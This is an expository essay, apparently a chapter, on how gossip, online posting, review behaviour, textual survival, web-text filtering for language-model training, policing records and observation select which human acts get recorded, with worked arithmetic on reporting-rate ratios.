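In these experiments, the experimenter gives everyone a story and asks them to recall it. In the village, somebody first has to think the ladder worth mentioning, and this is probably the main reason it doesn't get passed on. People may remember everyday dealings easily but still seldom talk about them. So the finding that scandal had no advantage in recall is compatible with the finding that people hear about more bad acts than good ones.

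Small differences in recall compound over a longer chain of retellings. If each retelling kept 80% of the details about dealings between people and 60% of other details, the advantage of the first kind would be 1.3 to 1 after one retelling and more than 3 to 1 after four. The chain is usually short in everyday gossip. About three-quarters of the exchanges in the Dutch study concerned something the teller knew first-hand. The effect should be stronger in a family legend that a grandson eventually wrote down.

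### Sparing people

People are careful about whom they gossip to. Dores Cruz and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they valued each relationship, and combined their answers into a score out of 100. The average score was 71 for their relationship with the person they were talking to and 48 for the one with the person they were talking about. When the gossip was about someone who had broken a norm, participants valued their relationship with that person about 21 points less than in other gossip. They also thought the person they were talking to valued the norm-breaker less, by about 12 points.

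Dores Cruz and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a culprit who hears about the gossip may retaliate, so it is safer to tell a friend who won't repeat it to him. The ratings can't show that this was the motive, since people may just think less of someone after he breaks a rule. Either way, stories about a man's wrongs will tend to circulate among people who don't much value him. His enemies' letters will contain more of these stories than his friends' letters, even if his friends know just as much.

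Friends may keep quiet out of kindness as well as fear. In *Parental Writing Selection Bias*, Kaufman (2024) describes how this affects what he writes about his children. He would like people to write more about their failures, because if many people try something and only those who succeed write about it, readers will think it works better than it does. He can write about his own mistakes, but he doesn't want to publish things about his children that they don't want public, or won't want public when they are older.

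An accurate account can become misleading if the writer doesn't report what happened later. Kaufman gives the example of a post about something his family tried that worked partly because the children did a good job with it. If they later stop doing a good job, he may not want to write a follow-up, so readers of the original post wouldn't learn that the success had ended.

Kaufman considers a rule that would remove this bias. He would write about something that made the children look good only if he would also have written about it had it made them look bad. He rejects it because a child can do something embarrassing in so many ways that the rule would exclude a huge fraction of what he could write.

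He does write about some of the children's failures. Sometimes he says that one of the children did something embarrassing without naming which. This doesn't always work, because some readers would know who it was, and some things are mortifying even if readers know only that it was one of the three. He can also include a minor failing from when a child was much younger, alongside something positive. The failures he includes are therefore likely to be older, milder and harder to trace to a particular child than the ones he leaves out. Mostly he asks readers to keep the bias in mind.

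When Kaufman asked one of his children about the problem, the child suggested that he write only about things that made a sibling look bad and the child look good. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in adults, who reported their own good deeds and heard about other people's bad ones.

A father's blog is a single case, and nobody has measured how many failures parents leave out. But his reasons for leaving them out would apply to many people who write about someone they love under that person's real name. They apply much less to a reporter writing about a stranger, and newspapers also have reasons to prefer sudden, bad events. Family letters can therefore make people look better than they were, while the local newspaper makes the same people look worse. Combining the two wouldn't necessarily correct either bias, because there is no reason to expect the misdeeds the family left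 out to balance the kindnesses the newspaper ignored. The direction of the error depends on who was telling whom, and about whom, so a correction that works for one kind of source could make the error in another worse.

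## Who writes, and what is kept

A record can mislead even if everyone who writes reports fairly what they see, because a few people usually do most of the writing.

Suppose that 100 villagers each have the same number of dealings in a year. Three of them drink at a rough inn, and one in five of their dealings is a wrong, compared with one in fifty for the other 97. Each letter a villager writes accurately describes one of their own dealings, picked at random, so nobody favours bad news. But the three drinkers write 97 letters between them, about 32 each, while the others write two each, or 194 altogether.

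Three of the hundred villagers have then written a third of the letters. Wrongs make up about 2.5% of the village's dealings but 8% of the dealings described in the letters. A reader who knew who wrote each letter could work out each villager's rate of wrongs and average the hundred rates, which should bring the estimate back to about 2.5%. This wouldn't work if the letters were unsigned or if some villagers never wrote.

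If the three drinkers saw the same mix of dealings as everyone else, the letters would be right on average, but they would be weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose each villager gives much the same account in every letter. The effective number of writers is then one divided by the sum of their squared shares of the letters. Each drinker wrote a ninth of the letters and each of the others wrote 2/291, so the sum is 3 × (1/9)² + 97 × (2/291)², or about 0.042. The 291 letters are about as reliable as letters from 24 people who all wrote the same number.

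### Most users write little or nothing

Researchers can often count how much each person writes online. Pew Research Center counted Americans' tweets over three months of 2021 and, in a later study (2024), the public videos that American adults posted on TikTok. *Census of Twitter users* covers Twitter in South Korea. Van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, counted posts on health forums. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments posted by 6.2 million people on Naver News, a South Korean news site, between 2008 and 2020.

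| Where | Most active users | Their share of the content | Includes people who never post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, US adults | 25% | 98% | yes |
| Twitter, US adults | 25% | 97% | yes |
| Twitter, South Korea | 10% | 80% | yes |
| Health forums | 1% | 74% | yes |
| Naver News comments | 10% | 50% | no |

The figure for Naver, where commenting looks the most equal, leaves out everyone who read the news without commenting. If nine readers in ten never commented, the most active 10% of readers wrote all the comments. About half of the American adults on TikTok had never posted a video.

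The Naver figure may also understate how unequal the commenters were. Kim and Noh report that the less active half of commenters wrote 15% of the comments, but also that most users post only one or two. If that is true of the whole 13 years, the less active half can't have written more than about 2.4% of the total. The 15% is therefore probably an average over shorter periods, when differences between commenters have less time to build up.

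This inequality seems to persist over time rather than arise only from particular events. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, divided eight datasets from X, YouTube and the loosely moderated network Gab into five-day periods. Inequality stayed broadly stable on each platform, although some measures drifted. The number of posts per person was sometimes fairly even within five days, while likes and replies were more consistently concentrated on a few people. A researcher who collects only popular posts will therefore usually sample an even narrower group.

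Researchers who begin with posts can't learn much about people who write none. In *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, researchers avoided this problem by recruiting 520 Americans, putting them into six private Reddit communities and asking them to discuss 20 political issues, so they knew who had stayed silent. According to the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, participants tended to write more after their contributions had received more upvotes than downvotes. If the approval caused this, readers' votes help determine who writes.

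### Are the busiest writers different?

The proportions in the village example come from Reddit. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) used a program to find insults, threats and other abuse in comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They called an account abusive if it had posted at least one comment that the program scored as severely toxic. These accounts were 3.1% of the total and wrote 33.3% of all comments, about 16 times as many per account as the rest.

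These accounts wrote about a third of the comments on Reddit, but toxic comments made up only 0.8% of the total, so between 2% and 3% of what the accounts wrote was toxic.

The definition also tends to pick out people who write a lot. About 0.09% of comments passed the stricter test used to label an account abusive. If every comment had that chance of passing, an account with ten comments would have less than a 1% chance of being labeled abusive, and an account with 1,000 would have a 59% chance. The busiest accounts would mostly be labeled abusive even if everyone on Reddit were equally polite. Kumar and colleagues found that requiring up to five such comments did not change their results, but busy accounts would also reach five sooner.

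Kim and Noh avoided this problem by grouping people according to how much they wrote before looking at what they wrote. They trained a program to label comments as civil, uncivil (rude or insulting) or hateful (attacking a social group), and ran it on a sample from each group.

| Commenters on Naver | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Next most active 9%, after the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
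| Most active 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

The most active commenters on Naver were clearly more hostile, but even the least active were hostile 39% of the time. The most active 1% wrote between 24 and 31 times as much as the average commenter, so they wrote roughly 27% of the comments. If everyone outside the top 10% were as civil as the least active 40%, about 49% of comments would be hostile, compared with 41% if every commenter had equal weight. Unequal writing would therefore make Naver's commenters look somewhat more hostile than they are, but most of the hostility would remain after correcting for it.

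The correction also leaves out readers who never comment, and these data can't show how they would have written. They might be milder, or they might have the same opinions and less spare time. The busiest writers' share of comments was highest on political news and the most popular stories, and it rose before presidential elections. A sample of comments taken during an election will therefore rely more heavily on those writers.

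### Who bothers to review a kettle

Strong feelings can also make people more likely to write. Most people whose kettle works have no reason to review it, but someone whose kettle leaked on the first morning does, and so does someone who loves it. Online ratings can therefore cluster at one and five stars even if most buyers have moderate opinions.

Suppose 1,000 people buy the kettle, and those with extreme opinions are the most likely to post a rating.

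| Stars | Buyers who would give this rating | Chance of posting it | Ratings posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 3 | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| 4 | 350 | 4% | 14 |
| 5 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The average rises only from 3.55 stars among buyers to 3.92 among posted ratings, but two-thirds of the posted ratings are one or five stars, when only a quarter of buyers would give those scores. The most common opinion among buyers is that the kettle is good but not perfect, yet someone reading the reviews would think that people either love it or hate it.

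Posted ratings alone can't show whether buyers were really divided or whether those with extreme opinions were more likely to post, because both could produce the same ratings. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to get ratings from buyers who did not volunteer them, for example by asking a random sample of buyers. If most of them answer and middle ratings become common, the excess of extreme ratings came from who chose to post.

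Even if every buyer of a kettle rated it, the ratings would leave out people who didn't like the look of it and never bought it. This doesn't matter to a maker who wants to know whether customers are satisfied, but it does to anyone using the ratings to learn what people in general like.

### What survives

Historians cannot survey ancient Romans who left no writing, so they have to work with what later generations kept. According to *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay on the site Schneier on Security, Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". The essay gives this as a reason people believe that Romans in general cared deeply about their republic.

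If those figures are right, Cicero used the word about 21 times as often, per word, as all the other surviving authors combined. Without his works, the word would be a third as common in the surviving texts. Cicero was a politician who spent much of his life arguing about how Rome should be governed, so his interest in the subject is weak evidence about whether a baker was interested in it.

Cicero wrote a great deal, as the owner of a busy Reddit account does, but his share of the surviving Roman texts also depended on later copying. For most of the time since his death, his works could survive only if people thought them worth copying by hand, and an author could be dropped at each round of copying. A modern reader who treats the surviving texts as a sample of Roman opinion is partly measuring what later scribes and teachers admired.

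The essay also describes how authors' choice of subject can distort the picture of a whole society. Norse sagas led people to imagine a culture made up mostly of Viking warriors, because poets rarely described the farmers who were the majority. Chivalric romances dealt with kings and courts, so readers long pictured the Middle Ages as a world of monarchies and forgot its many republics. Giving each surviving poet equal weight wouldn't correct this distortion, because they mostly left out the same people. Historians would need other evidence about farmers, such as the remains of their houses and fields.

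### What the filters remove

Web pages go through a similar selection much faster. Many developers of language models start with Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, for pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Before pretraining, developers usually filter out pages that seem badly written or are in the wrong language.

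In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) investigated whose pages these filters remove. They found 10.3 million websites whose creators described themselves on an "about" page, and took one other page from each site at random. They used the descriptions to infer the creators' interests, occupations and locations, and whether each site belonged to a person or an organisation. They then tested ten filters based on published accounts of models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA.

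Five of the filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that developers considered good, such as Wikipedia, books, or pages that Reddit users linked to. A sixth, called Gopher, applies rules about things like length, repetition and the use of common words. The remaining four estimate whether a page is in English.

For most of the filters, Lucy and colleagues simulated a mild policy that discards the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and a strict one that keeps only the highest-scoring 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to who wrote a page, the mild policy would discard about 10% of any group's pages and the strict one would keep about 10%.

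Under the mild policy, the filter modelled on GPT-3's discarded 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. Under the strict policy, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers'. A filter trained to prefer text like Wikipedia discarded about 20% of pages by people who described themselves as "momma" or "mama", and under the strict policy it kept 31% of composers' pages. The scores of all five filters based on resemblance also had a small association with occupational prestige, and pages from less prestigious occupations tended to score lower.

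How much these filters change a collection depends greatly on how strict the policy is. Under the strict policy, three of them kept between 27% and 32% of pages from news and media sites, which would roughly triple the share of news in the collection. Under the mild policy, the same three discarded between 16% and 21% of pages from a group of sites typified by the word "blog". The filter that discarded 16% would reduce that group's share by only about 7%, because it also discards many other pages.

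Newspapers favour sudden and bad events, so a strict filter of this kind could make a collection more violent even though it doesn't select pages by what people did. This is an inference, because Lucy and colleagues didn't study how pages described people's behaviour. By contrast, Gopher's rules discarded fewer blog pages than pages on almost any other topic, and one of the language filters also favoured blogs. Filters trained on pages linked from Reddit are likely to favour the interests of its most frequent posters.

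Lucy and colleagues found that filters discarded organisations' pages more often than individuals', though they had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. Gopher's rules, for example, discarded 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Part of the reason is that many organisations run shops, whose pages list products and repeat text, but nearly every filter also discarded a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages on the same topic.

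The English filters disadvantaged some people who do write in English. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many of these pages included a translation or mixed two languages, and the filters sometimes misclassified the names of people, places and products as another language. A shopkeeper who welcomes customers in both English and Chinese is therefore more likely to be left out of the collection than one who writes only in English. Asian pages still scored lower when the analysis allowed for topic and length.

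These filters were used for models released between about 2020 and 2023. Lucy and colleagues tested them one at a time, whereas developers combine them. Developers of commercial models also often don't describe their filtering in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. The study is good evidence that ordinary filters can favour some people's writing over others', but it doesn't show what text any current model was trained on.

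### Whose English, and when

A collection could treat every group of writers equally and still consist mostly of one kind of writing. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) argue in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* that a language model always models some variety of language. Linguists use "variety" for any type of language, from the whole of English to one politician's speeches. Grieve and colleagues define a variety by who produces the language (dialect), in what situation (register) and when (period). A woman who writes a complaint to the council and a note to her sister uses the same dialect in two registers.

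A variety of a language can be treated as a population of texts, and any collection of texts as a sample from one. A language model learns the patterns in its training texts, so it models whatever variety they represent, even if the sample is poor and the developers don't know which variety it is. Trott's *What "language" is a language model a model of?* gives the example of a collection that is 60% Wikipedia, 20% news and 20% social media. A model trained on it learns a different mixture from one trained on transcripts of late-night phone calls, although most people would say that both had learned English.

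The claim is close to true by definition, because any set of texts belongs to some variety if the variety is defined broadly enough. It becomes useful when a developer wants to model one variety but has collected another. More text of the same kind won't fix that mismatch, and Grieve and colleagues recommend deciding which varieties a model should represent and then collecting text to match. Their position paper is mainly about words and grammar, and they don't measure how register affects accounts of behaviour. But register must have some effect, since the man who rents out ladders would record returns in his ledger and probably not in his letters.

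Ordinary conversation is the most obviously missing kind of language. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, language models are trained on writing and on scripted speech from films and television, but have minimal access to unscripted talk, which is the vast majority of speech. Scripts are a poor replacement, since police dramas, for example, make up a quarter of prime-time television.

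The essay argues that this could make people seem more quarrelsome than they are, because an argument on social media leaves a permanent trace but making up later in person leaves none. The essay doesn't measure this risk, but the recordings of everyday gossip give it some support, since about three-quarters of that talk was neutral.

Collecting such talk on a large scale would be difficult. The essay mentions a company that offers to pay people to record their phone calls for training, and warns that doing this widely would cause massive privacy concerns. The participants would also be volunteers who knew they were being recorded, and they might keep their worst quarrels out of the recordings.

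Recordings of conversations would still be incomplete, because people who are face to face can leave out even more than letter-writers. They can see the same things and often know the same people. When a man tells his neighbour "she brought it back", meaning a ladder, the neighbour may know at once who and what he means. A transcript would preserve a decent act that no letter mentioned, but a stranger reading it might not be able to tell what was returned.

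## Why observed actions are also a selected sample

The actions people observe are a selected sample, just as the things they choose to say and write about one another are. Someone who saw the woman carry the ladder back wouldn't need to read about it in a letter, but nobody can watch everything. Observers look in some places more than others, and people behave differently when they think someone is looking. Some acts never happen simply because the occasion for them never arises. And the acts that people remember seeing or reading about are seldom typical.

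### Where the police look

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Lum and Isaac, compares police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that didn't depend on the police. The police records came from 2010, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. Lum and Isaac made their estimate by combining a 2011 national health survey with data on who lived in the city.

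According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), police had reported about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard, which are poorer, non-white areas, as in other neighbourhoods. Estimated drug use, however, was spread evenly across the city.

If drug crime were equally common in areas of similar population, these figures would mean that an offence in the heavily policed areas was 200 times as likely to enter the police files as one elsewhere. The estimate is too rough to support that number. A national survey can suggest how many people of a certain age or income use drugs, but it can't identify a street where use is unusually high for the people who live there. The estimate also places drug crimes where users live, while police record them where they make arrests. HRDAG's *FAQs on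 Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights research group where Lum and Isaac worked, defends this by pointing out that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than selling, and that selling is less likely to happen near home. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. If drug crime were ten times as common in the heavily policed areas, an offence there would still be 20 times as likely to be recorded.

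Lum and Isaac also ran the police data through an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, which predicts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. According to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the algorithm would have sent officers back to neighbourhoods they were already over-policing. This was a simulation, but the problem it demonstrates doesn't depend on the estimate of drug use being right.

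Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but the police files contain six offences from one and four from the other. Each day a program sends a patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds one offence wherever it goes. After 90 days, the files contain 96 offences from the first district and still four from the second. Every entry is accurate, and officers saw each offence themselves.

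Drug use seldom has a victim who will report it. Even when a crime does have a victim, the police often don't hear about it. Each year the United States government asks a large sample of households which crimes they have suffered and whether anyone told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that the police learned of 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) doesn't include these shares. People may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, don't want to get the offender into trouble, or think that the crime was trivial or that the police wouldn't help.

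The reporting rate varies widely between crimes. The police heard about 75% of car thefts but only about 25% of other household thefts. As a result, car thefts make up about 19% of the thefts known to the police, compared with about 7% of all these thefts in the survey. Someone who used police files to plan a campaign against theft would therefore put too much effort into cars, unless they cared more about the thefts that victims thought worth reporting.

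The survey is a better guide to how much crime there is, but its results depend on how the interviewers ask. In 2024, half the sample answered an old questionnaire and half a new one. The old one produced an estimate of 13.1 million property crimes, and the new one about 17 million of the same kinds, leaving out vandalism. The 48% and 30% come from the old questionnaire and would change if the police had heard about the additional crimes at a different rate. The shares for particular violent crimes are also unreliable because they come from half the usual sample. The share of robberies reported, for example, went from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. The survey can't count murders because it depends on interviewing the victims.

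### When someone is watching

Being watched can change what people do, as well as whether anyone records it. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts tested this in 2006 in a university coffee room, where people put money for their drinks in an honesty box. They hung a picture above the box, sometimes of eyes and sometimes of flowers. People paid nearly three times as much when the picture was of eyes. The study covered only one coffee room, and later experiments with pictures of eyes have had mixed results, so its estimate of the effect's size is unreliable.

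A real observer could have a larger effect than a picture, and watching for longer can't remove that effect. Suppose people take half their drinks when they are alone. They pay for 30% of those, and for 90% of the drinks they take when someone else is in the room. They pay for 60% overall, but a researcher who sat in the room for a year would record 90%.

One remedy is to record people at moments they can't predict. Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, did this with the kind of wearable recorder used to study gossip. Their 186 participants were 11 women with rheumatoid arthritis, 73 healthy adults in a meditation trial, and 102 people who were either women with breast cancer or their partners. The device switched itself on for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes, over one or two weekends. Participants knew that researchers would study a broad set of daily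 behaviours, but nobody specifically mentioned moral ones.

Research assistants listened to 19,063 clips containing speech and noted whether the wearer did any of 14 things, seven good and seven bad.

| Good behaviour | Share of clips | Bad behaviour | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering help or support | 16.2% | Complaining or whining | 7.8% |
| Showing sympathy or concern | 6.1% | Criticising | 4.6% |
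| Showing affection | 4.2% | Expressing pessimism | 0.8% |
| Praising | 3.8% | Blaming | 0.8% |
| Showing gratitude | 3.2% | Being sarcastic | 0.6% |
| Expressing hope | 2.0% | Being condescending | 0.6% |
| Apologising | 1.6% | Bragging | 0.3% |

Added together, these come to about 2.4 good behaviours for every bad one. When people reported their own acts to Hofmann and colleagues, the ratio was close to this, at three to one, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The 2.4 figure depends on which behaviours the researchers chose to count, and it falls to about 1.4 without offers of help. It's also debatable whether pessimism is a moral failing, and the assistants hardly agreed on who was being pessimistic.

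The recorder was on for between 4% and 9% of the time, depending on the settings. This does little to distort the balance of good and bad, because a timer is as likely to miss a thank-you as an insult of the same length. Whether an act makes a recognisable sound matters more. Bollich and colleagues counted only what people said, so they couldn't detect cheating, and they left out heroism because it is too rare. If the woman returned the ladder without a word, the recording would miss the act itself, although it might include her neighbour thanking her. Clips of less than a minute also contain little of what led up to a remark, and they can't show the speaker's motives.

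Most wearers say they forget about the recorder, but they can have some control over what researchers hear. In *Associations between psychometrically assessed life history strategy and daily behavior*, which used the same kind of recorder, wearers could listen to their clips in private and delete any they wished. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* describes how recording laws require some wearers to put on a button that warns other people. Those people may then become more careful, even if the wearer has forgotten about the device.

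Bollich's dissertation, *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, compares recordings like these with what participants and people close to them said about the participants' behaviour. The two sets of accounts agreed moderately with each other, but neither matched the recordings well. Some of the accounts were probably wrong, but a friend may also have been thinking of promises kept or secrets betrayed, which a few hours of clips would seldom capture.

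### Situations that never arise

If a storeroom door is always locked, nobody steals from the room and nobody is tempted to. An observer would see no thefts whether the villagers were honest or not. He would be right about how often people stole, but he couldn't tell from this what they would do if someone left the door open.

The number of times a person does something is the number of opportunities he has multiplied by the fraction he takes. Suppose a man accepts nine out of ten drinks he is offered. Knowing this, he mostly avoids the inn, so in a year he is offered ten drinks and has nine. His brother is offered 200 and has 40. Someone who counted their drinks would think the brother had less self-control, although the brother refuses 80% of the drinks he is offered. If the first man avoided the inn completely, nobody watching him could learn how he responds to an offer.

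Bollich and colleagues found that people who behaved well or badly on one weekend tended to do so again weeks later, with average correlations of about 0.5 between weekends (a correlation of 1 would mean perfect consistency). They acknowledge that this could be because people were in the same situations each time. One woman criticised others in 22% of her conversations, while ten people never did so in any recording. She may be unusually critical, or she may live with someone who often gives her reason to criticise. People also partly choose their situations, so a man may seem calm because he avoids people who annoy him.

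The differences between the three groups fit this explanation. The women with breast cancer and their partners offered help or support in 20.6% of their clips and showed sympathy or concern in 8%. For the women with arthritis, the figures were 4.7% and 2.5%. Couples dealing with cancer treatment presumably have more occasion to help and comfort each other, which could produce the gap even if they were no kinder than anyone else. But there were only 11 women with arthritis, and the assistants agreed poorly on how much help individuals within each group offered. To separate kindness from opportunity, researchers would need to record both how often someone needed help and how often someone gave it. Inferring what people want from their choices has the same problem, because researchers can't observe whether people would have chosen options they never had.

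### The thirty-eight witnesses

One well-known case can influence what people believe more than thousands of ordinary ones. Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley sexually assaulted and murdered Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York. The *Long Island Press* reported the killing the same day. Two weeks later, Martin Gansberg wrote on the front page of the *New York Times* that 38 respectable citizens had watched for more than half an hour while the killer attacked her three times, and that none had phoned the police during the assault.

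The story prompted the psychologists Latané and Darley to run experiments on why people fail to help. They found that a person is less likely to help when others are present than when alone, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, looked at ten of the most popular undergraduate textbooks in social psychology. All ten told the story and claimed that nobody had intervened or called the police until Genovese was dead.

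Using trial transcripts and other legal documents, along with the research of a local historian, Manning, Levine and Collins found little to support this version:

- Only three of the witnesses at the trial had seen Genovese and Moseley together, and none of them reported seeing the stabbing. A prosecutor later said that his office had found about half a dozen usable witnesses who saw what was going on. Nobody has ever produced a list of the 38.
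- There were two attacks, not three. One witness shouted and frightened Moseley away from the first, and Genovese then got up and walked out of sight around the building.
- The second attack took place in a stairwell, where none of the trial witnesses could see it.
- A man who was 15 at the time later swore that his father had phoned the police after the first attack. Another neighbour, Sophie Farrar, reportedly called them and then ran to Genovese, who was still alive when they arrived.

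Some of this evidence is weak, because residents who said decades later that someone had called the police had an obvious reason to want it to be true. The prosecutor also thought that many people had heard the screams, possibly more than 38. Manning and colleagues don't claim that everyone behaved well, and they consider the bystander effect well supported by later experiments.

Most of the story's faults were reporting errors, which checking corrected. But even an accurate version would have been a poor basis for beliefs about bystanders, because the newspaper chose this murder out of many for the neighbours' apparent indifference. If the shout from the window had driven Moseley off for good, the attack would probably not have made the front page, and no textbook would have used it as an example of people helping.

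### Quarrels on camera

To find out how often bystanders help, researchers need incidents that were not selected for how the bystanders behaved. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues used street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. They counted bystanders as intervening if they tried to calm the people involved, got between them, pulled an aggressor away, or comforted or helped a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. This rate did not differ significantly between the cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

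This is compatible with the bystander effect, which concerns what each person does. On average, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so roughly three-quarters did nothing that the researchers counted as help. But a victim needs only one person to help, and if each of 16 people independently had a 14% chance of stepping in, somebody would do so about 91% of the time. In the footage, each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by 1.1.

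Earlier studies, which Philpot and colleagues list, had found much less intervention.

| Source of evidence | Conflicts in which a bystander stepped in |
|---|---|
| Police files on assaults, published 1983 | 10.8% |
| Observers in bars, published 1999 and 2013 | 26.2% to 39.5% |
| Police files on public assaults, published 2017 | 73.8% |
| Street cameras | 90.9% |

The studies didn't all count the same things, and the 1983 figure, for example, covers only attempts to mediate. Philpot and colleagues also argue, probably correctly, that police files and on-the-spot observers miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight. But police files would understate intervention even if they described every recorded fight perfectly, because a quarrel that bystanders calm down may never reach the police. Suppose bystanders step in during 900 out of 1,000 quarrels. If 2% of those 900 end in an assault that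 reaches the police, compared with 40% of the other 100, the files will contain 18 assaults in which someone stepped in and 40 in which nobody did. A researcher using the files would put the rate of intervention at 31% instead of 90%.

The camera footage is less exposed to this problem, but people selected it too. Operators had instructions to record every conflict, including mild disagreements, and usually began when they noticed signs of anger. They were presumably more likely to notice a long argument with a crowd around it than a quick shove in a doorway. Because a crowd makes help more likely, the footage may overstate how often people help. However, operators may also have missed arguments that a friend ended within seconds, which would bias the footage in the other direction.

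Philpot and colleagues then reduced 1,225 clips to 219. They removed duplicates, robberies and other incidents that weren't conflicts, clips in which police or paramedics were there from the start, and footage too poor or too broken up to analyse. The clips had no sound, so they couldn't count anyone who only shouted at the attacker to stop, as the witness in Queens had done.

The location of the cameras probably matters most. They covered city centres with many bars and restaurants, where the streets are busy and some people have been drinking, which may make them more willing to take risks. The study is therefore strong evidence that someone usually steps in when people fight on a busy street in these city centres. It is much weaker evidence about a residential street before dawn, and no evidence about the stairwell where Moseley killed Genovese.

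## What can be calculated from a selected record

If we knew how many times more likely one kind of act was to be recorded than another, we could use the record to estimate how often people did one relative to the other. The arithmetic is simple, but the record doesn't contain that ratio.

### From acts to entries

In the village, wrongs make up 4% of dealings and have a reporting rate of 1 in 5, so 0.04 × 1/5 = 0.8% of all dealings are wrongs that get into a letter. Decent dealings that get into a letter make up 0.96 × 1/80 = 1.2%. The letters therefore cover 2% of all dealings, and wrongs are 0.8/2, or 40%, of what they cover. In general, if kind i has base rate pᵢ and reporting rate rᵢ, its share of the record is

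qᵢ = pᵢrᵢ / (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …)

where the sum runs over every kind of act and equals the fraction of all acts that anyone recorded.

When there are only two kinds, it is easier to work with odds. A base rate of 4% is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Dividing the share for wrongs by the share for decent dealings cancels the sum, which leaves

odds in the record = true odds × reporting-rate ratio

The ratio in the village is 16, so the odds in the letters are 16 to 24, or two wrongs for every three decent dealings.

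The same ratio has a different effect on rare acts and common ones. A ratio of 16 turns a true share of 0.1% into 1.6%, which is almost 16 times as much. It turns 4% into 40%, and 50% into 94%.

The ratios of successive stages multiply here too. Suppose 1% of acts are of some kind, and each of three stages is twice as likely to keep an act of that kind as any other act. The odds rise from 1:99 to 8:99, so acts of that kind make up 8 in 107 entries, or about 7.5%.

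Some comparisons are still valid when the record is selected. If wrongs fall from 40% of one decade's letters to 25% of the next decade's, the odds in the letters have halved, from 2:3 to 1:3. If the reporting-rate ratio stayed the same, the true odds have halved too, whatever that ratio is. However, the same fall could occur without any change in how the villagers behaved if they started writing about wrongs less readily.

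### Mentions per crash

Dividing Gordon and Van Durme's count of web mentions for each kind of crash by the number of those crashes in the United States in 2006 gives a rough comparison of how heavily people report each kind.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Web mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

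A plane crash received about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Planes accounted for about one in 53,500 crashes but 23% of the mentions.

The formula still works if mentions per act replace the reporting rate, but it then gives shares of mentions rather than shares of recorded acts.

The estimates are very rough, because the mentions aren't confined to American crashes in 2006 and include retellings and fiction. Gordon and Van Durme searched for "crash" and "accident" but not for "collision" or "pile-up", so they may have missed more mentions of car crashes than of plane crashes. They also counted any event that damaged a plane as a plane crash, so the 83 could include minor incidents.

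Even large errors wouldn't close the gap. If only one in 100 plane mentions referred to those 83 crashes, and every car mention referred to an American crash in 2006, each plane crash would still have about 73 mentions, or 180 times as many as each car crash. The gap would probably be narrower per death than per crash, because one plane can carry hundreds of people.

### Why more of the same doesn't help

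Suppose half the acts in a record are unkind. This could happen if 1% of all acts were unkind and unkind acts were 99 times as likely to be recorded as kind ones. It could also happen if 50% were unkind and people recorded unkind and kind acts at the same rate, or if 90% were unkind and unkind acts were a ninth as likely to be recorded. Any true share above 0% and below 100% could produce this record, given the right ratio between the two recording rates.

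A larger record of the same kind makes the reader more certain that half of the recorded acts are unkind, but it doesn't help him choose between these explanations. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. The odds in the record are identifiable, but calculating the true odds also requires the ratio of the rates at which unkind and kind acts are recorded, which has to come from outside the record.

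*Social Event Extraction* (O'Connor, 2017), a talk on using news reports to study diplomacy and police killings, describes inference from text in a similar way. A text depends both on what is happening in society and on how people come to write about it, so anyone who uses the text to learn about society has to assume something about how it came to be written.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. For Bayesian and direct-likelihood methods, the data must be "missing at random", and what governs which data are missing must be distinct from what the analyst is trying to estimate.

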